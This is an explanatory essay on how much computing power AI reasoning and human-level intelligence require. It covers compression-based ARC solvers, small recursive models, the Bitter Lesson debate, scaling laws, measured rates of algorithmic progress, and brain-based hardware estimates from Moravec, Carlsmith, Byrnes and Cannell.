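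The rules have little in common, but simple ones seem more likely than complicated ones. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by measuring simplicity in bits. *MADIL* (2025), which applies the principle to ARC, starts from the cost of listing a grid cell by cell. With ten colours, each cell takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so a ten-by-ten grid takes 332 bits plus a few for its size. If a model *M* captures a pattern in the data *D*, it is cheaper to write down the model and then only what the model leaves open:

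$L(M,D) = L(M) + L(D|M)$

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) gives the link to probability. In the most efficient code, something with probability P(*x*) takes −log₂ P(*x*) bits, so common things get short codes. Substituting this into the formula gives

$L(M,D) = -\log_2\big[P(M)\,P(D|M)\big]$

The product in brackets is the numerator of Bayes' rule. The denominator is the same for every model, so the model with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability. If two rules both reproduce the examples exactly, and one takes 20 bits to write down and the other 30, the shorter rule is 2^10 (about a thousand) times more probable.

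A rule may also have exceptions. Correcting one cell of a ten-by-ten grid takes about 10 bits, enough to specify which of the 100 cells is wrong and which of the nine other colours it should have. A more complicated rule that gets one more cell right is therefore better only if it takes fewer than 10 extra bits.

These lengths depend on the description language, so designing the language means choosing the prior. A rotation, for example, takes only a few bits in a language with a command for it, but perhaps hundreds in a language without one.

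### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used a neural network to look for short descriptions, because searching through all programs would take far too long. Their system, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone.

The network's input is a set of random numbers, *z*, whose means μ and variances Σ it can adjust. Its output is a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing answer. Training reduces the sum

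$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\text{known cells}} \ln P(\text{correct colour})$

The first term measures how much information *z* contains about the puzzle, and it is zero if *z* is pure noise. The second measures how much information it would take to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. This is variational inference, with *z* as the unknown. The second term doesn't include the missing answer, so the network fills it in with whatever fits a short description of the known grids.

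Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours alike, and all rotations and mirror images alike, unless *z* contains information that distinguishes them. One puzzle requires colouring boxes according to their position: red above the centre, blue below, green to the right and yellow to the left. After 350 training steps, the network usually put the right colours in those boxes. Liao and Gu examined *z* after training and found a table matching colours to directions, as well as the positions of the lines between the boxes.

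CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test. A standard image network that was also trained only on the puzzle it was attempting solved 0.75%. More training probably wouldn't have helped CompressARC much, since it had already reached 20.75% after 1,250 of its 2,000 training steps.

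Much of the difference comes from the design. CompressARC can fill in gaps, crop a picture and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. Liao and Gu believe that its abilities come from particular layers, which they designed for that purpose using the public training puzzles. They also list an older brute-force search that combined hand-written rules and, without learning anything, solved 40% of a different set of puzzles.

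It is also doubtful that CompressARC's descriptions are short. Listing ten grids of ten by ten cells directly takes about 3,300 bits, while storing the network's 76,000 weights at 16 bits each takes 1.2 million. The sum that the network minimises leaves out the weights, an omission that Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". CompressARC's success shows that a strong prior can achieve a lot with one puzzle, but it is unclear how much compression contributed.

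### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results by running a small network many times. Her Tiny Recursive Model keeps the puzzle *x*, a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once, using the same network *f*:

$z \leftarrow f(x,y,z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y,z)$

Three such cycles make one round of improvement, and the model goes through up to 16 rounds. The network has only two layers, but it runs so many times in each round that the round takes as much processing as a single pass through 42 layers.

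A larger network did worse on very hard sudokus. After training on 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer network solved 87.4% of new puzzles, while a four-layer network with fewer repetitions solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised the training puzzles, but says she has no theory to back this up.

For ARC, the Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and learns from 1,000 copies of each puzzle, altered by recolouring, rotating, flipping or shifting. CompressARC has most of these symmetries built into its design, whereas this model must use compute to learn them. Training took about three days on four H100 data-centre cards. The model then solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. A network nearly four times larger that answered in a single pass solved 21% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and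 none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

At $2 an hour per card, the training would cost about $600, or $1.50 for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The model also trains on the worked examples in those puzzles, so a new set of puzzles requires more training. It gives only one answer, even when several are possible. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several successors, including one that uses amortised variational inference to represent a range of answers.

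### Small models against large ones

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC contests, gave both projects awards for their papers. It also reported CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 results of larger systems.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing or cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | about 4% | 20 minutes on a gaming card |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% | about $1.50, including training |
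| OpenAI o3, high compute (2024) | 87.5% | | over $200 |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with repeated refinement (2025) | | 54% | about $30 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | over 90% | over 90% | very low |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from a commentary, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which calls the cost per puzzle negligible. The scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles, because the small models answered public ones and ARC Prize keeps others secret for its official tests. People do well on both versions of ARC-AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

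In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model beat several language models thousands of times its size, but the best large models are now far ahead of it. Some of their lead may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that many language models do significantly worse on puzzles that aren't public.

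The costs in the table leave out the large models' original training. CompressARC uses at most about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per puzzle, the most its graphics card can do in 20 minutes. GPT-4's training may have taken 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough for CompressARC to work on 250 million puzzles. For ARC alone, CompressARC needs much less compute in total, but the large model can also translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so its training compute is spread over all those tasks.

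Training on a large body of text also supplies a prior. Redwood Research's *Getting 50 SOTA on ARC-AGI with GPT* describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and a checker chose among them by testing whether they reproduced the puzzle's examples. This solved about half the puzzles in the public test set. The method works much like rejection sampling, which usually fails when the evidence is as detailed as several complete grids. There are about 10^200 strings of 100 typed characters, so 8,000 random strings would almost certainly not include a solution. 8,000 programs from the language model are sometimes enough because most of them are sensible.

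Scale can even produce a learner that needs little experience of a new task. In ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 version made up of small games, the player must discover the rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once the best models have figured out how a game works, they generally need about as many actions as people do, whereas brute-force methods need many more.

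However, performance doesn't depend only on training compute. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training. OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material when its memory filled up. The model also wrote less text than before.

### The Bitter Lesson

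Rich Sutton would not be surprised that large general models overtook systems with hand-built priors. His argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) has roughly four premises:

1. Computing keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Building human knowledge into an AI system helps at first, but progress then levels off.
3. General methods that can make use of more computing, above all search and learning, keep improving.
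4. The contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down by hand.

He concludes that researchers should build methods that can discover things, and stop building in what people have already discovered. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he says researchers repeatedly put their own knowledge into programs, and methods that used more computing then outperformed those programs.

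The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He disputed the first premise by pointing out that the regular doubling of chip performance was slowing down. AI companies have since compensated largely by buying more chips, which gives them more compute but doesn't make it cheaper.

Brooks's other main objection, to the second premise, was that successful image networks rely on human insight, because their designers built in the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. In his view, people have simply moved their knowledge from the rules of a program to the design of the network and the choice of data. CompressARC fits this description well.

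The evidence from chess for the second premise is mixed. Deep Blue relied on thousands of hand-made features as well as speed, and better software later got far more out of each position it examined. But Stockfish's programmers have since replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, as Sutton would expect.

Sutton's speech recognition example fits poorly with a reading of his essay as a case against Bayesian methods. In his account, the hidden Markov model, a general probabilistic method, replaced hand-written knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. It used more computing than its rivals, but it was feasible only because dynamic programming avoids summing over every path separately.

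The third premise also requires enough data. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) that learners need built-in assumptions where data are scarce. Handwriting fit this pattern, since the Bayesian method did better on the original drawings and a neural network did better after its training set grew. A chess program can generate more data by playing itself, but a doctor studying a rare disease has only the data from existing patients.

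The fourth premise seems the strongest. Nobody has managed to write down by hand what a person knows about everyday life, but language models have learned much of it from text. Even if all four premises are true, though, they only describe which research strategy works best while computing gets cheaper. They don't show that the most successful methods need as much compute as they use, and researchers may later find a general method that needs far less.

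### What a scaling law measures

People who expect AI to need enormous amounts of compute often cite scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training models of different sizes. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the formula

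$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \dfrac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \dfrac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. If a developer divides a compute budget *C* between parameters and data in the best way, both fractions shrink at the same rate, in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$, with

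$\gamma = \dfrac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154$

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute ($2^{1/\gamma}$). Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table starts from that model and assumes that the trend continues.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
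| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.06 | 1.75 |

The factor of 90 is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's graphs, and their exponents imply a factor of about 50. The loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so halving the reducible part doesn't necessarily halve the model's mistakes in mathematics or medicine.

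More importantly, the formula describes what happened when people trained one kind of network, in one way, on one body of text. Such a curve can be a misleading guide to how much compute a task inherently needs. Someone who plotted gradient descent's running time on hidden parity might conclude that finding the ten switches that matter among a thousand would always take an impossible amount of compute, but Gaussian elimination can find them on a home computer.

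A learner has to read the data it uses, which sets a lower bound on its compute. Reading Chinchilla's training text once takes at least 1.4 × 10^12 operations, and training the model took about 400 billion times as many. The true minimum may be much higher than the lower bound, but the scaling law doesn't show what it is.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given quality of text prediction fell by about a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a higher rate, though broadly consistent with earlier work, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale.

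A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimated a much higher rate for 2023 to 2025. For each score on a combined index of tests, the researcher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, while an average weighted by judgement gave a factor of nearly 60.

Those figures are fragile because the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. A critic suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had inflated the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The researcher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

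Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about three a year.

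| What fell | Factor per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given quality of text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6 years |
| Training compute for a given test score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 1.7–2.5 years |
| Price of running a model with a given test score, 2024–2025 | 5–10 | 3–4 years |
| The part of that price fall due to better methods | 3 | 6 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figures of 16 to 60 include everything that helps a later model catch up, including extra training in step-by-step reasoning, tuning for the tests, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. The small model's total excludes the compute that went into the large one, much as a chess network's training compute excludes the years of Stockfish analysis it learned from. Ho and colleagues' original factor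 of three leaves out most of these gains because it covers only the first stage of training, on ordinary text.

The rate at which prices fall also depends on the starting level. On a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. New abilities get cheaper quickly at first, perhaps because the first model to reach them is rarely efficient. Running a whole test on a typical new model still costs as much as before or more, because newer models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning.

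In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a 10-fold gain in training efficiency. Other innovations in the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain from better methods that earlier estimates had implied for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain appeared only at large scale. The biggest contribution came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. For example, suppose reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.10}$ with an old method and $C^{-0.15}$ with a new one, and the two do equally well at some small compute budget. At 100 times that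 budget, the old method would need 10 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. At $10^8$ times that budget, it would need 10,000 times as much.

Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rates. Someone who trains a model from scratch on a home computer gets little benefit from improvements that appear mainly at data-centre scale. Distillation can pass some of the benefit on to small models, but only after someone has trained a large one.

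## How little computing human-level intelligence could run on

If somebody already had a program as capable as a human mind, including everything it needs to have learned, they would only need computing power to run it. Estimates of the hardware required range from a 1980s office computer to about a thousand data-centre graphics cards.

### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

The lowest estimate is Yudkowsky's. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes his answer to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had asked how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities.) Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could "probably" get human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, out of a 286, perhaps with clumsier movements, "or maybe not, I don't know".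 He wouldn't be surprised if human programmers' ingenuity levelled off at needing a home computer from 1995, and he said it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

Byrnes knows of no written argument for either figure. In the transcript of another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky does explain why he ignores the brain, the usual yardstick. He argues that we know enough about how people and computers use energy to see that we can't work out one's energy use from the other's. He expects the same to be true of computation, so that anyone who learned how a general intelligence works would stop using the brain to estimate how much computing a machine needs. He has specific ideas about this but is unwilling to share them, because correct ones would help people build such a machine. Ngo answered that learning more details had sometimes moved him away from Yudkowsky's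 views. Unless Yudkowsky shares his ideas, nobody else can check whether the low figures follow from them.

One objection to the 286 is that it couldn't keep up with video. A camera that takes 24 pictures a second, each 640 by 480 pixels, delivers about 7.4 million pixels a second. A 286 running at 12.5 million clock cycles a second needs at least two cycles per instruction, so it can carry out at most about 6 million instructions a second. It couldn't even add up the brightness of all those pixels as they arrive, let alone recognise anything in them.

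But a program needn't read every pixel. Suppose a robot has to catch a ball using a camera that takes smaller pictures, of 320 by 240 pixels. A basic image filter combines each pixel with its neighbours, using nine multiplications at 13 cycles each and nine additions at 7. That makes 180 cycles per pixel, or 1.1 seconds per picture, which is too slow to catch the ball. If the program looks at only one pixel in 16, it can find the ball roughly in 0.07 seconds, and after that it can process only the small patch where the ball must be next. Human vision works a little like this, since it is sharp only in a small area at the centre. So the pixel count isn't a lower bound on the computing that seeing takes. The result is still discouraging, because ten of these quick looks per second would occupy about 70% of the chip's time, and catching a ball is a small part of what people do.

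Memory sets a separate limit. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, which is the plain text of about 16 long books, or perhaps 80 with strong compression. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated to do human-level work with so little stored knowledge, and he thinks the chip is too slow to work out whatever it can't store each time it's needed. The home computers of 1995 were about fifty times faster, but many had only 8 megabytes of working memory, so the same objection applies to them.

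It remains a hunch, because nobody has worked out how many bits a human-level mind needs. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that such a computer could hold the genome of a very simple bacterium (about 1.3 million letters) and a model of every atom in its largest protein. The commenter argues it would be very hard to prove that the machine couldn't design a better computer for itself. That may be true, but a machine that took centuries to do so wouldn't be running at human speed.

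### Chess programs, insects and crows

Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that programs much smaller than a human brain might do a good deal of intellectual work. A program that plays chess far better than any person needs less computing than an insect's brain, though people used to think chess drew on all their intelligence. As a rough check, Byrnes compared a chess network like AlphaZero's, which probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses (connections between neurons). Christiano finds it conceivable that a mind no more powerful than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would outdo people at both. He grants that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but says nobody knows how much better.

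The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses an analogy to explain how a brain could be so wasteful. A child owns a $5,000 gaming computer, but her parents have locked it so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, which does a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Evolution shaped brains for tasks such as swinging through trees, so a person playing chess may be doing something like building that calculator. If science is like this too, a machine designed for it might need only a small fraction of the brain's computing, though nobody has measured that fraction.

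### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The brain gives an upper bound on how much computing human-level intelligence needs, because a computer that does as much computing as a brain, and uses it equally well, has enough. To put a number on that bound, we have to express the brain's computing in a computer's units.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computers already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina checks a million points for edges or movement about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such check, so matching the retina takes

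$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$

instructions per second. By Moravec's reckoning the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step assumes that all brain tissue computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Moravec also gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000, which lowers the total a hundredfold, to 10^12. Volume may be the fairer measure, since many neurons in the brain have far more connections than those in the retina.

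Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating while examining roughly 250,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue did. If a position takes about as much work in both programs, Kasparov's efficiency falls to one in several million. Either the brain is extremely inefficient at chess, as Christiano's remark suggests, or the estimate of 10^14 is too high, and the chess comparison can't show which.

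In a statement for the website Edge, Moravec explained that his figure is for a program that reproduces the jobs done by groups of a few hundred neurons, such as detecting an edge. Imitating every neuron separately would take more computing, perhaps much more. But with good models of neurons and a complete wiring diagram, people could run the network without having to discover efficient methods for each job.

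Moravec forecast that computers of this power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so he was nearly right about speed. But he also allowed one byte of memory per synapse, or 100 terabytes in all, which is about 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt to put a number on the brain is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* It compares four methods:

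- The mechanistic method counts the signals in the brain and estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce the effect of each.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy use and the least energy that physics allows for a computation.
- The communication method compares how much information passes between parts of the brain with how much computers can move.

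For the mechanistic method, Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which each one receives spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP for each, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. His middle estimate is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

The limit method gives a much higher ceiling. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Some people expect evolution to have brought the brain close to that limit, but Byrnes disagrees because much of the brain's energy goes on carrying signals along nerve fibres, which moves bits without computing anything. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy physically required, which Jacob Cannell, who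 writes about AI and the brain's efficiency, disputes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Their dispute matters more for how much cooler or smaller future computers could be than for how many operations a mind needs. A brain could waste energy on every operation and still need all of them, or use very little energy on operations that a better design would skip.

### From synapses to one gaming card

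Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and chooses values near the bottom of each range.

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

He rejects 10^15 synapses because the figure seems to go back to an unexplained number in a talk, and because only some kinds of neuron have thousands of synapses each. To estimate the arithmetic per spike, he cites a model in which neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, combine their inputs with little more than "and" and "or". That would take much less than one FLOP per spike, though he strongly suspects that real synapses do other things too.

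Byrnes then expects a further saving, perhaps a hundredfold, from not simulating individual neurons, though he says he doesn't justify that number. He expects simulating neurons to be wasteful in the same way as having a laptop multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes vastly longer than multiplying them directly. His example in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* is a ring of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round. A program could track all 30 neurons and their connections, or replace them with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

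In December 2025 he added a measured case, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 million cycles per second. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a PC running at 3 billion. Less faithful imitations ran the same games well enough on 1990s PCs running at 25 million.

These examples show that imitating every detail takes a lot of computing. They are weaker evidence that 10^14 is too high, because a model with one FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly all the detail of a real neuron, so the figure may include some of the saving that Byrnes expects. Even the less faithful imitations of the console needed a machine about eight times as fast as the original. Replacing 30 neurons with a sine wave also requires knowing that they produce one, and nobody yet knows what most of the cortex computes.

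Byrnes regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is enough for human-level intelligence at human speed. He defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows three years of improvements after it becomes widely known how to build such a system. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC released in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

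The median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound, even though the question set a lower standard than matching von Neumann. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms. He also suggests that an enormous language model might meet the lower standard by a kind of brute force.

He lists several ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss a principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with scale, and still haven't found it years later. The next is that he or everyone else has failed to think of some problem. His argument about memory could also be confused, in which case a mind would need 10 to 100 terabytes. Finally, people might build an overcomplicated system in which only a small part is necessary, though he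 expects somebody to find that part within three years.

### How much a mind has to remember

Byrnes's estimate of memory starts from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes and that it would still hold a hundred times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like. One person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about 1 gigabyte. This knowledge seems to occupy about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives the same total, and that rate seems high to him.

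Ten gigabytes of knowledge would fit easily in the memory of an RTX 4090. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from that memory, so a program could go through everything the mind knows 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that it would need to. People don't seem to compare what they see with everything they remember. For example, a man looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing from his schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing.

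In June 2024 Byrnes corrected this estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes puts these at about 3 gigabytes after compression, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes is four times the card's memory, so at that limit the knowledge would no longer fit on the card.

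His second correction was that a learner needs more room than its useful knowledge takes up. It may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. This is Bayesian updating on a large scale, and it would explain why developers get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Once training is over, they can discard the hypotheses that never gained support. A mind that keeps learning can't discard them all, but Byrnes guesses that fewer than 1% of the brain's signals involve them.

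### Cannell's objections

Cannell, commenting on Byrnes's essay, accepts that the brain sends about 10^14 signals through its synapses per second but denies that a graphics card rated at about 10^14 FLOP/s can reproduce them. His first reason is that each neuron connects to only a few of the neurons around it. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies every entry in a table of numbers, including the zeros that stand for missing connections. With those zeros, the table for the brain's 10^14 connections has at least 10^15 entries. Updating them all 100 times a second would take at least 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

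The second objection is about memory bandwidth. A graphics card is fast when it fetches a weight once and uses it on many inputs, but a single mind thinking one thought at a time would use most weights only once per fetch. At about one byte per operation, it would have to fetch 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so it would need about 100 cards. Those cards would hold only 2.4 terabytes in total, and storing one byte for each synapse would take about 4,000 cards.

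Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation. For 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, the arithmetic would need only 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards running at their theoretical best. But storing the 68 terabytes of weights would take roughly 960 cards, costing about $24 million.

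Cannell's third objection to Byrnes's claim that 10 gigabytes are enough is that compact storage always requires extra computing. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but a program has to run the whole network to find the colour of one point. If the scene is stored as a large table, the program can look the point up in a few steps. Dynamic programming similarly uses memory to avoid repeating work. On this view, the brain's 100 trillion synapses may be what lets it think with little computing, even if they hold much less than 100 terabytes of information. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell adds that being slow lets the brain make full use of its enormous memory and bandwidth. He concludes that a superintelligence on similar hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock rate. One commenter replied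 that people can give an AI more hardware, which they can't do for a brain.

Byrnes answers that if all those synapses saved computing, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one token and learn from it, while a tenth of the cortex, spending 0.3 seconds on one thought, would use ten times as much, 3 × 10^12. His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At 6 FLOP for each of its 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, so the cortex would use only about three times as much. Cannell made a similar correction and called the brain and GPT-3 roughly equal. He added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data or less. Nobody knows how many tokens one thought is worth, so this comparison can't settle much.

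Byrnes also answers that a program needn't copy the brain's circuit. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately in every part of the visual field, while an image network learns it once and applies the same weights everywhere. He thinks groups of perhaps 100 neurons may work as one unit, which a programmer could write in an entirely different way. Cannell replies that experiments have found language models and the brain's language areas computing much the same things, and concludes that the task largely determines the solution. Byrnes isn't convinced. He says scientists who had never thought of sharing weights would find many similarities between the visual cortex and a wasteful network that doesn't share them, and would wrongly conclude that the cortex was such a network.

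The table compares the low estimates with those based on the brain.

| | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | under 10^7 | 16 megabytes |
| Home computer of 1995 | about 10^8 | often 8 megabytes |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 100 terabytes |
| Byrnes, as corrected | at most 10^14 | at most 100 gigabytes |
| Cannell, with a dense network | 10^17 | about 100 terabytes for the connections |

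Cannell's objections are strong against running a copy of the brain's wiring on a gaming card, but they matter less if a more compact method exists. Shared weights are such a method for part of vision. They also ease the bandwidth problem there, because the card can fetch a weight once and use it across the whole picture. Nobody has shown that a similar shortcut would save a factor of a thousand for memories, language or planning. Byrnes's 75% therefore depends mostly on what he expects researchers to discover.

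### The cost of training compared with running

A brain also has to learn. If it computes at a steady rate, raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that training an AI would take perhaps several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky was extrapolating from language models.

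The two ratios give very different training totals. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years of learning takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the rough estimate for training GPT-4. With a ratio of 300 million, training takes about 10^30 FLOP, or 100,000 times that estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered an estimate close to the lower figure in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. As *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains, she multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by about 30 years to get 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied this by about 1,000, because machines tend to be less efficient than biological ones. She gave this approach a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already afford such training and none had produced a transformative system.

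Byrnes replies that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same disadvantage twice, because converting the brain's activity into FLOP already accounts for the difference between neurons and chips. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the brain learns in a fundamentally different way from today's neural networks and that people will work out how. Anyone who doubts either assumption has much less reason to expect the low figure.

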